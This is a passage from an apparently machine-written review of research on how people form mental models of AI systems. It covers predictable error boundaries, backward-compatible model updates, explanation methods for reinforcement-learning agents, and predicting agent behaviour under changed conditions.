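With the less accurate but predictable AI, she computes the 20 small circles herself and makes no mistakes. With the more accurate but erratic one, she can't tell which 10 labels are wrong, so the best she can do is accept every label. The erratic AI would have to be 96% accurate to match the predictable one.

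This result depends on her learning the rule quickly. Each small circle she wrongly accepts costs 16 cents, so if she made eight such mistakes in the first 100 objects, she would have done better with the erratic AI. It also depends on mistakes being expensive. If a wrong label cost 4 cents instead of 16, the two AIs would tie at 320 cents, and if it cost less, the more accurate AI would do better. Bansal and colleagues therefore advise developers to weigh the accuracy they would lose by choosing a simpler error boundary against the mistakes that people would avoid.

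### Updates that break a mental model

Even a worker who has learned the AI's error boundary may lose that advantage when the developer replaces the AI. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has used a 95% accurate system for a year and learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a 98% accurate version that makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she keeps accepting its advice about them.

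They tested this in the assembly-line game. Workers labelled 150 objects, and halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, the update only removed mistakes. For example, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it was now wrong only about small ones. For others, the update also introduced new mistakes. The first kind of update improved team performance, but with the second kind, teams did worse than if Marvin had never been updated, because the workers had to learn a new error boundary.

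For a worker who always knows when Marvin is wrong, the update raises average earnings from 3.2 to 3.4 cents per object, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Accepting a single wrong label costs 16 cents, more than the entire gain.

Software developers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues adapt the term to people's expectations. Let $A(x, u)$ be true if $u$ is the right action for input $x$. An update from model $h_1$ to $h_2$ is locally compatible with a person's mental model $m$ if

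$$\forall x,\; [m(x) \wedge A(x, h_1(x))] \Rightarrow A(x, h_2(x)).$$

In words, wherever she trusted the old model and it was right, the new one is right too. Developers rarely know what each user believes, so there is also a stricter condition, global compatibility, which leaves out $m$ and requires the new model to be right wherever the old one was. Few updates achieve this, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes with a compatibility score. If $R_1$ is the set of cases that the old model gets right and $R_2$ the set that the new model gets right, the score is

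$$C = \frac{|R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1|}$$

The bars count the cases in a set, so the score is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right.

To see whether ordinary training produces compatible updates, the researchers trained models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Accuracy improved every time, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. A score of 0.40 means the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Most real updates are less drastic than a 25-fold increase in data, so these scores may be lower than usual. Adding a penalty during training for mistakes on cases the old model got right raised compatibility, with little loss of accuracy at first and then more.

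A high compatibility score doesn't guarantee that users are safe, because the score counts new errors without reflecting whether they fall where people have learned to trust the system. In the hospital example, suppose the old system is right about 950 of 1,000 patients and the new one about 980. Even if all 20 of the new system's mistakes concern patients the old one got right, the score is 930/950, or about 0.98. But if those 20 patients are all elderly, they belong to the group the doctor has stopped checking.

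### Game agents with planted failures

Marvin's mistakes follow a rule about a single object, but an agent in a game acts many times as circumstances change. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of such agents for the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Participants with 50 to 100 hours of experience in the strategy game StarCraft II defended a base against waves of enemies. They could control all their soldiers themselves or hand some over to an AI helper trained by reinforcement learning.

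The researchers had altered the helpers to fail under specific conditions. For example, when an enemy was in the bottom-left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers, the helper stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. Participants first played alone, then with a helper, and then with a helper after studying explanations of its recorded actions. After the explanations, they had a better understanding of when the helper would fail, and they scored higher. The study found no evidence that either improved significantly without explanations.

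Participants got better at choosing when to use the helper, and those who understood the condition above often also positioned their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom-left quarter, so that the failure never occurred. A player who knows why an agent fails can sometimes keep it out of the situations that cause the failure. This makes an accurate mental model more valuable to the player than to a doctor who knows where a classifier fails, since she can only check those cases herself.

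Some of the participants' mistakes were hard to correct with explanations. The helper performed badly in about a third of the waves, and several participants decided after a few failures that it was terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way. Some described the helper as if it were a person, for instance as "scared of the big enemies". According to the researchers, people also read complex tactics into simple behaviour such as attacking whatever was nearest. One participant, for example, thought the helper was going after the biggest enemy and directing its soldiers individually.

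Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable but complicated one. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because it didn't compare simple agents with complex ones. The explanations also came with a guided tutorial, reading aloud and contrasting examples of good and bad play, so it is hard to tell which part helped. Each planted failure had a definite cause that could be explained. In earlier work on the Atari game Amidar, researchers on the same project found agents that had memorised what to do in familiar situations. They couldn't produce sensible explanations of those agents' choices, because there was no general rule to explain.

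### Judging an AI's ability against one's own

To decide whether to rely on an AI, people need some idea of how good it is and how good they are themselves. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated how many questions they had got right and how many another person or an AI system had got right. The researchers matched the AI's accuracy to the other person's on each topic. Two-thirds of the participants then saw the true scores.

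Participants who never saw the true scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more of the 12 questions right than they did, but expected another person to get only 0.8 more. Participants who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even after 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 questions higher than people who had done equally well. Participants also misjudged their own performance, giving themselves a similar score even when the other person or AI got about three fewer questions right.

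Kelly and colleagues analysed the estimates with item response theory, a method that psychologists and educators use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of a test. In its basic form, the number of questions that person $i$ answers correctly in set $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = f(a_i - d_j)$$

where $a_i$ is ability, $d_j$ is difficulty, and $f$ turns the difference into a score with some random variation. The researchers applied this to the estimates as well as the real scores, so that $a$ could also stand for how able a participant thought the AI was. They then compared a version with one ability for all topics and a version with a separate ability for each. The second predicted participants' later estimates better, so people did notice that an AI could be stronger in one topic than another.

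But they expected an AI's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's. In the groups with a weak AI, participants at first overestimated it overall but underestimated its scores in mathematics and video games. After the first four sets, they lowered their estimates for all four topics by a similar amount, including the two that had been too low. By the end, their estimates for individual topics still hadn't reached the true scores, so in effect they had learned the AI's average accuracy faster than its error boundary.

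This study used language models available in January 2023. Today's models would do far better at trivia, so a high opinion of them would be more accurate now. But their abilities are still uneven, so people would still be wrong to expect a model's skill at one task to match its skill at another.

### How researchers find out what people believe

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from what people say or do. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, lists the usual methods: interviewing people, asking them to think aloud or to teach someone else how the system works, giving them comprehension questions or prediction tests, and having them draw the system or sort cards about it. Each method is based on a different assumption about what a mental model is, so the results are hard to compare.

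*Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy, 2026) reviewed 88 such studies and found that some assess how well people understand a particular system, while others explore what people believe about a whole class of systems, such as voice assistants or self-driving cars. Researchers chose their methods based more on the kind of system and the habits of their research community than on any theory of mental models. The review also found that the distinction between functional and structural models leaves out much of how people think about AI, such as using analogies or treating it like a person, as some of the StarCraft players did.

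Interviews can miss knowledge that people use but can't put into words, as may have happened with some of the good predictors in the wavy-line experiment. Such people can do well on a prediction test, but the test doesn't show which of them know the rule. A single test also doesn't show how a person's mental model develops. One worker, for example, needed about 45 objects to connect Marvin's mistakes with small circles.

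Choices to accept or override advice are an even less direct measure, because they also depend on what is at stake. With Marvin's payoffs, a worker who thinks a label is 75% likely to be right and a worker who is certain it is wrong should both press "Compute". We therefore can't tell from that choice whether a worker thinks Marvin is probably right. Kelly and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for estimates and paying a bonus for accurate ones.

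AI agents that act on a user's behalf are harder to study in this way because they act across files, applications and websites. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that a coding agent can't read the files listed in *.gitignore*, which tells a version-control program what to leave out. If she is wrong, the agent may send passwords or other sensitive data to an outside company. Testing whether she can predict the quality of the agent's code would not reveal this misunderstanding.

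### Does a good team need accurate predictions?

One might object that people can work well with an AI without being able to predict its mistakes, if it is accurate enough that they can accept everything. In the assembly-line game, an erratic AI that is 99% accurate would earn 380 cents per 100 objects, compared with 320 cents for the predictable but less accurate one. Knowing the erratic AI's error boundary would add only 16 cents. This argument applies to more tasks as AI systems improve.

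It depends on the cost of the remaining mistakes, though. If each wrong label cost 400 cents instead of 16, accepting every answer from the 99% accurate AI would lose the worker 4 cents per 100 objects, and she would do better to ignore it. She could profit from the AI only if she had some idea of which answers were wrong.

People might check each output instead of predicting which ones will be wrong. This works well when checking is easy and people do it. In Rismani and colleagues' experiment, every participant noticed that the assistant made spelling and grammar mistakes, which are among the easiest to check, yet the letters still contained errors. Narayanan and Feigh's experiment suggests that checking can partly make up for a poor mental model. Participants placed food and a generator in a storm-struck city, with advice from two AI agents that were each right half the time. Some participants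 were told that the agents might process the same information inconsistently, and how this would affect the maps they produced. The others were more vigilant, but the informed participants made better decisions over time, without working more slowly or reporting a heavier workload.

A third option is for the system to make the prediction. Ma and colleagues built an interface that estimated how likely the AI and the user each were to be right about a given case. Users judged from facts about a person whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The interface inferred each user's decision rules from a few of her judgments, let her correct the rules, and then applied them to similar past cases to calculate how often she would have been right. One version displayed both estimates, and two others used them to adjust the procedure or the recommendation. In an experiment with 293 people,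 all three versions led to more appropriate trust and better team results than showing only the AI's confidence, particularly when the AI was wrong.

The objection is partly right, since these users did better without having to work out the AI's error boundary themselves. But the interface still had to predict when the AI would be wrong, which it did using past cases with known answers. For kinds of cases missing from those records, it may give a poor estimate of the AI's chance of being right, and a user who relies on that estimate may have no mental model of her own to use instead.

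## Explaining the decisions of agents that act over many steps

Unlike a classifier, an agent that plays a game or controls a robot makes a series of decisions, and each one changes the situation the agent faces next.

Prediction errors compound over many steps. Suppose an observer of the four-room grid predicts any single move with 90% accuracy and her errors are independent. She has a 59% chance of predicting the next five moves correctly ($0.9^5$), but only a 12% chance of predicting the whole 20-move route. If an experimenter shows her the agent's true position after each move, her errors no longer compound, so one-step and multi-step scores aren't comparable.

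The agent also often has more than one correct action. From the top-left corner of the grid, moving down and moving right both begin a shortest route to the marker, so someone who knows exactly what the agent is heading for may still have to guess its first move.

Finally, training rewards an agent for long-run results, so its best move may look like a mistake. Many agents learn a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$:

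$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots \mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward after $t$ further steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The agent takes the action with the highest value. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a game agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ that tended to launch suicidal attacks when its health was low. One participant in the experiment explained the attacks by reasoning that if the agent survived in a weak state, it might later have to attack its own side to stay alive and would lose many points for doing so.

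### Four kinds of explanation

A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect the agent's output. Anderson and colleagues made theirs by altering one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and recalculating $Q$. The more the value changed, the brighter the object appeared. If a tank is bright, the viewer knows it matters, but not whether the agent will attack it or leave it alone. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that the explanations researchers derive from saliency maps of game agents are often subjective and impossible to falsify. They recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, which researchers can then test by changing the game.

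Reward decomposition splits the agent's estimate of future reward by type of reward, so that $Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$, and displays each part as a bar. Suppose attacking a strong fort has bars of +110 for harm to enemies and −50 for harm to friends, while attacking a weak fort has bars of +70 and −30. The agent attacks the strong fort because its total is higher (60 compared with 40), and the viewer can see that it does so despite the greater expected harm to friends.

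The bars can also be puzzling. Anderson and colleagues' agent had large negative bars for harming friends, even though it never seemed to attack them after training unless it had no other option. During training it had sometimes acted at random, and its estimates still included the penalties for harming friends by accident.

Causal explanations link an action to the agent's goal through a chain of effects. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) drew by hand a graph of how four actions in StarCraft II affect nine quantities, then learned the size of each effect from recorded play. For example, supply depots allow more soldiers, who destroy more enemy units and buildings. If someone asks why the agent didn't build barracks, the software compares the current state, which has one supply depot, with a state that has three, where barracks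 would be the better choice. Its explanation is that the agent built a supply depot because it needs more of them to destroy enemy units and buildings.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the equations learned by this method describe the game and not the policy, so they explain why an action would be good, which may not be why the agent chose it. The paper replaces the equations with a decision tree trained to copy the agent's choices. The tree predicted the agent's next action better in all six test environments, although in the hardest, a walking robot, it was right only 68% of the time.

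Experiential explanations use information from the agent's training that $Q$ merges into one number. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train an extra network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward $c$:

$$U_c(s_t,a_t)=\left|r^{c}_{t+1}\right|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

Because the formula ignores the sign of the reward, $U_c$ measures how strongly a goal or a danger affects a state. When a user asks why the agent went up instead of down, the software simulates both routes and compares the average influences along them. The resulting explanation might be that the lower route passes close to dangerous blue obstacles. In a simple grid, the action selected using the combined influence predictors matched the agent's 72% of the time, and more than 90% of the time where the influences were strongest.

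### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson and colleagues tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people with no training in AI, most of whom had played strategy games. In a simple game built for the experiment, the agent had to attack one of four quadrants of a map at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted each choice before seeing what the agent did. After each prediction, one group also saw saliency maps, another reward bars, a third both and a fourth neither, so the explanations could help only with later predictions.

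At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Across all groups, people who had seen reward bars scored significantly higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the difference for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). Only eight people noticed that the agent overestimated harm to friends, and all of them had seen reward bars.

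The predictions gave no such clear result. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and accuracy depended heavily on the situation:

- At four decision points, at least 75% of the people without explanations were right, so explanations had little to add.
- At two, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing.
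- At three, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with neither did best.

At one decision point, a participant without explanations correctly predicted that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to combine the agent's own health, the distinction between friends and enemies, and a supposed preference for healthy enemies, and chose the wrong quadrant. Having both explanations also slowed people down by more than the sum of the delays from each one alone, and people with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of the experiment, reports that the combination placed a disproportionate mental load on them.

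A participant can therefore describe an agent correctly without being able to predict what it will do. For example, they can write that the agent maximises its future score and still not know which quadrant that favours. The test situations also resembled the explained ones, because they came from the same game and the researchers deliberately repeated some types of object while varying their health.

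In an earlier study of an agent playing Pacman, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), saliency maps helped people predict the agent's behaviour no more than plain screenshots did.

### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

Madumal and colleagues showed 120 online workers five short clips of their StarCraft II agent. Workers in three of the four groups could ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. All the workers then watched eight new clips and chose from a list what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned nothing. A "relevant variable" explanation gives only a quantity that the action is likely to increase. In the last column, "I don't know" counts as wrong.

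| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 68% |
| Causal, with more detail | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 56% |
| None | 8.53 | 53% |

Causal explanations led to significantly better predictions than no explanation (p = 0.006) or relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034), but the more detailed version did not. Causal explanations raised scores by 2.4 points over no explanation, or about one more correct prediction out of eight.

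Four of the eight clips involved a causal chain that participants had already seen, with different numbers. The other four required them to combine chains from different examples, and they did slightly worse on these. Combining chains tests understanding better than repeating familiar cases does. But the agent was playing the same game against the same kind of opponent, so the study doesn't show whether causal explanations help when the agent's conditions change.

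*Distal Explanations* repeated the comparison with 90 people and three scenarios built in StarCraft II. It also tested a type of explanation that adds which later action the current one makes possible. For example, training soldiers makes an attack possible. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy an enemy base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
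| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build together with the participant | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation only in the first scenario, and a second statistical test there fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal ones only in the third. Participants in that scenario chose their own next action to help the agent, so the study's largest gain was in coordinating with the agent rather than predicting it.

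Software by Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (*CausalXRL*, 2026) learns the causal graph from recorded games, so nobody has to draw it by hand, although experts still choose the variables. Eight experienced players of strategy games answered questions about an agent's behaviour, giving eight correct answers out of eight with the causal models and four out of eight without them. The researchers call the study exploratory. Even if the 16 answers were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The two conditions also differed in more than the explanation, because only the players without causal models could look back at earlier states.

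### Learning which obstacle is dangerous

Alabdulkarim and colleagues showed 81 people three small grids in which an agent had to go either up or down to reach a green square. One kind of coloured shape was dangerous, but participants didn't know which. After each participant guessed the agent's route in the first grid, the software made the shapes along that route the dangerous ones, so that every guess was wrong. Participants then saw the agent's real choice, with or without an explanation, and predicted its direction in the other two grids.

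| Explanation | Second grid | Third grid | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiential | 90.5% | 95.2% | 85.7% |
| Heatmap of the agent's values | 78.9% | 78.9% | 63.2% |
| Average value of each route | 81.0% | 81.0% | 66.7% |
| None | 75.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% |

Tossing a coin would get both right 25% of the time. Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was significant. With experiential explanations, 18 of 21 people answered correctly, compared with 11 of 20 with no explanation. One more mistake in the first group would have made this difference non-significant by the usual tests.

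The task also suited these explanations unusually well. Participants only needed to learn which shape was dangerous. The explanations gave them this information, and the same shape stayed dangerous in the later grids. An explanation that the agent avoids blue squares would be much less helpful in a grid with a new kind of hazard, or for an agent that has to weigh several dangers.

### Predicting without explanations

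Even without explanations, most people in that experiment predicted correctly after seeing the agent's choice once or twice. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people predict from observation alone. In a grid with walls and coloured blocks, its agents followed ten scripts, such as patrolling the edge clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner. People watched three complete runs and the first 20 steps of another, then predicted the next five actions.

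The researchers compared them with ROTE, a method that asks a language model to write short programs that could have produced the observed moves. ROTE weights each program $\lambda$ by how well it fits the history $h$ of observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$:

$$p(\lambda\mid h)\propto p(\lambda)\prod_i p(a_i\mid o_i,\lambda)$$

For example, a program that patrols clockwise loses weight each time the agent moves anticlockwise. ROTE then predicts the action whose supporting programs have the most total weight.

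When predicting several steps ahead, ROTE got 52% of moves right, compared with 34% for a language model that predicted the moves directly and 17% for random guessing among the six actions. ROTE did not do significantly worse than people, either on the next move (p = 0.31) or over several moves (p = 0.17). This doesn't establish that they are equally good, and people had seen three more runs of each agent than ROTE had. When human players acted out the scripts, people were better than ROTE at predicting purposeful behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and ROTE was better at predicting some repetitive patterns.

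This baseline may be too optimistic for trained policies. Every scripted agent follows a rule that someone could write down in a few lines, but a neural network may have learned no such rule, like the Amidar agents.

### The case for objective measures

Gyevnar and Towers argue that research on explaining agents that act over many steps should stop treating users' opinions as proof that an explanation works. Many studies don't involve people, and those that do often ask participants only how satisfying or clear they found an explanation. The answers can depend on how the questions are worded and who takes part. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to first say who an explanation is for and what it should help those users do, and then measure whether it changes what the users do.

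For developers looking for faults, Gyevnar and Towers propose prediction tests at several timescales. These include predicting the agent's next action, its final goal and, between the two, its next sub-goal, such as crossing the nearest bridge. Predicting sub-goals avoids much of the problem of compounding errors, since an observer can be right about the bridge without knowing every step towards it. But researchers have no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goal and may have to label examples by hand. Gyevnar and Towers also propose a form of counterfactual simulation. For people who work alongside an agent, they propose measuring how much the team achieves and how often its members get in each other's way.

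The experiments above suggest that this would change some conclusions. Participants rated experiential explanations as significantly more satisfying and understandable than heatmaps, but their predictions did not differ significantly. In Madumal and colleagues' study, causal explanations improved predictions, but people did not rate them as significantly easier to understand. Ratings alone would have been misleading in both cases. Gyevnar and Towers still want researchers to collect ratings, partly to check whether people's confidence matches their accuracy.

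One objection to objective tests is that each favours some explanations and rules out others. For example, a next-action test can't be used with explanations that mention the action, even though a user might find the action the most useful thing to know. Using several tests reduces this problem.

Objective measures alone also don't make studies comparable. Anderson and colleagues let people choose from all the actions available to the agent, Madumal and colleagues from a short list, and Alabdulkarim and colleagues from two directions. Gyevnar and Towers therefore call for shared benchmarks and for environments closer to real uses. Such benchmarks would also need to specify how much the test situations differ from the ones explained to people, because a study with objective measures can still test people only on situations much like those they have already seen.

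## Predicting behaviour outside the training conditions

Someone who has watched an agent cross the four-room grid from the top-left room may have to predict what it will do when it starts in another room, when the floor is a different colour, or when the floor is so slippery that each move carries it too far. The runs she has watched help with some of these predictions and are almost useless for others, and she can't always tell which predictions they help with.

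### What training runs can reveal

Wibowo and colleagues classify changes by which part of the interaction differs: the starting state, how the environment produces observations, the software and hardware that carry out the policy, how the world responds to actions, or the reward. An observer who has to predict a behaviour cares more about whether she could have seen it in any run under the training conditions. Frost and colleagues distinguish five kinds of change on that basis. The table applies them to the grid and adds misread sensors.

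| Change | Example | Can runs under training conditions help? |
|---|---|---|
| New but reachable start | The agent starts in the top-right room | Yes, if someone steers the agent there first |
| Unreachable state | The floor has a new colour | Not directly |
| Change the agent doesn't perceive | A piece of wall in a far corner is missing | Yes |
| Local change in how the world responds | One square is slippery | Yes, for what the agent does after it slips |
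| Global change in how the world responds | Every square is slippery | Very little |
| Misread sensors | Glare hides the marker | Yes, if the observer knows what the sensors report |

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024), in *Explore-Go*, call a state reachable if some sequence of actions could take the agent there from a training start $s_0$:

$$S_r=\{\,s : P(s_k=s \mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{k-1})>0 \text{ for some } k \text{ and } a_0,\ldots,a_{k-1}\}$$

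A developer can test a policy in a reachable state that ordinary runs never visit, such as a square in the top-right room, by steering the agent there, handing control back to the policy and recording what happens. Steering can't test the policy on a new floor colour, because no sequence of moves changes the colour of the floor. An agent that acts perfectly in every reachable state can still be arbitrarily bad on a new colour.

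A change that looks trivial to a person may greatly affect a policy's behaviour. In Amidar, the player earns points by travelling along each line segment of a board while avoiding enemies. When Witty and colleagues filled in one segment in advance, which left the player closer to finishing the level, their agent's reward fell to about a tenth of its usual level. After changes like this one, or a new starting position, the agent mostly stood still. The altered levels weren't much harder in themselves, since agents trained on them scored 77% (filled segments) and 90% (new starting positions) of what the original agent scored on the normal level.

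Knowing how an agent trained helps people predict its behaviour in new situations. Weltevrede and colleagues used four training tasks, each with its own background colour and starting position. Along the best routes, an agent could choose the right move from the colour alone. An agent that trained mainly on those routes failed when the background was a new colour, but one that also trained on many other squares succeeded. An observer who knew which squares each agent had trained on would have had good reason to expect this difference.

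A missing piece of wall leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged only if the network represents the scene in nearly the same way as before, which people can't see from outside. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how unfamiliar a state $s$ is to the network by its distance from the nearest training state:

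$$\min_{s^*\in\mathcal{S}}\lVert F(s^*)-F(s)\rVert^2$$

Here $F(s)$ is the list of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of stored training states. Witty and colleagues had found that Amidar agents did worse in states where such distances were larger. Druce and colleagues showed the measure to some of their 18 participants, along with a written commentary and previews of how the agent would do on altered boards. All participants then looked at 36 still images and predicted how well each of three agents would perform. Those who had seen the extra information predicted only slightly better, and the researchers considered the result inconclusive.

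If only one square is slippery, the observer may not foresee the slip, but she can still use earlier runs from the square where the agent lands to predict what it does next. If every square is slippery, runs from the same square soon differ from the ones she watched.

A policy acts on its sensor readings even when they are wrong, and even someone watching the camera feed may not notice the error. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent at first starts on the left 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left 30% of the time, and the camera image is mirrored. The feed shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so nothing looks different until the agent moves. None of the robustness studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for comparison tested a change in how the agent's observations are produced.

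Developers can sometimes simulate how a policy will behave in conditions it wasn't trained on. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video-generating model to predict how well a robot policy would perform in altered scenes. The model predicted that distracting objects would lower performance the least, a new background more, and a new object to handle the most. Trials on real robots confirmed that order. People could also base their predictions on such videos, but those predictions would depend on the video model's accuracy in scenes that may be new to it too.

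### How much it helps to assume competence

An observer might try to predict an agent's behaviour in new situations by assuming that the agent is competent and asking what it would be sensible for it to do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can predict this way. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent has learned exactly what each of its actions leads to in training, and that it always chooses the action with the best expected result.

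One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI recommends B. A hospital then wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which keeps their blood pressure at a good level. In training, 60% of patients had poor blood pressure, and the data don't show how well the treatments would have worked for them if it had been good. At least two internal models of the disease fit the training data perfectly:

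| Treatment | Works in training | With the second drug, model 1 | With the second drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with model 1 will keep recommending B, while one with model 2 will switch to A. Watching the AI treat more of the original patients won't show which model it has, because both models make the same predictions about those patients.

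The observer can rule out an action only by finding another that does better under every internal model that fits the data. This is generally easier if the new condition was already common in training. If nearly all the original patients had had good blood pressure, the two models could have differed only slightly.

These limits apply to someone who sees only the agent's behaviour. An observer who also knows how developers trained the agent may be able to rule out more. But trained policies are often less orderly than the agents in this theory. For example, a policy trained to play Amidar can stand still because someone has already filled in a line segment, which isn't a sensible response.

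### Ten videos and a new room

Frost and colleagues tested whether people could predict an agent's behaviour from a reachable starting point they might not have seen. They trained the agent to cross the four-room grid from the top-left room, and recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant watched ten videos of the agent and then answered ten questions. The researchers chose the videos in one of three ways:

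- **Random:** ordinary runs from the training room, picked at random.
- **Critical states:** runs from the training room containing the moments when the policy was most certain of its next move.
- **Counterfactual states:** runs in which a separate exploration policy first steered the agent towards a randomly chosen square anywhere in the grid, after which the agent's own policy took over.

The researchers steered the agent to new squares instead of placing it there, so that every state in the videos was one it could reach.

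In one task, 30 participants saw the agent in a different room and had to choose which of three videos showed what it did next. (The paper calls this room the top-right room in some places and the bottom-right in others.) The agent usually failed from that room. One of the two wrong videos came from a policy that always reached the goal, and the other from a policy that failed in a visibly different way.

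In the other task, 57 participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given starting position, which could be in any of the four rooms. One of the two agents could succeed only from the top-left room, and the other only from the bottom-right.

| Videos | Chose the true continuation (chance 33%) | Predicted success or failure correctly (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
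| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual states | 36% | 69% |

People who saw counterfactual states were significantly better than the other two groups at choosing the true continuation. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted success.

Random guessing would get a third of the continuations right, so people who scored 4% must have had some reason to prefer a wrong answer. They had watched the agent start in the top-left room, where it typically succeeded, so they probably chose the wrong video that showed it succeeding again. Frost and colleagues report only how often people were right, not which wrong video they chose, but they noticed that many participants seemed to assume that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

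Counterfactual videos seem to have corrected this assumption but taught people little about what the agent did instead, since 36% is hardly better than guessing. Most of these participants had probably seen the agent in the room they were asked about. If each video was equally likely to start in any of the four rooms, the chance that none of the ten started in a particular room is $0.75^{10}$, or about 6%.

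The success predictions are also less impressive than they look. Each agent failed when starting from three of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always answered "it will fail" would score about 75%, higher than any group's score.

The continuation task had only ten people per group, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers also wrote the exploration policy by hand, using complete knowledge of a simple grid. Their experiment therefore tests whether varied starting points help people, but not whether developers could find them in a complicated environment. The researchers also expected the method to work for local changes and for changes the agent doesn't perceive, but they tested only new starting positions.

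### Finding the cue an agent relies on

People sometimes need to know whether an agent depends on something that will be missing later. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) built agents with this dependence for several Atari games, including Breakout, where the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. They added a row of dots to the top of each frame and trained agents to copy a strong expert agent. In the overfitted agents' frames, the dots encoded the expert's most likely next move. The control agents saw random dots, so they had to use the game itself.

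All the agents scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers couldn't tell the overfitted agents from the others by watching them. But an overfitted agent would lose its main source of information in an ordinary game without the dots.

The researchers showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

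| Answer | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted agent | 48% | 26% |
| Control agent | 36% | 58% |
| Can't tell | 16% | 16% |

Without the maps, 68% of the students thought the overfitted agent relied mainly on the ball, but with the maps, 68% correctly answered that it relied mainly on the dots.

All the students saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could come from watching the agents twice. This probably doesn't explain much of it, because several students wrote that they had changed their minds when they saw the agent attend to the dots. The dots were also unusually easy to recognise as a problem, since they play no part in Breakout. A viewer learns much less from a map that highlights the ball, because a robust agent and a brittle one may both use the ball.

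The students judged how robust the strategies were, but they didn't predict what either agent would do without the dots. Someone who identifies the overfitted agent may still not know whether it will freeze, move at random or play a little worse.

### A sorting robot and unfamiliar objects

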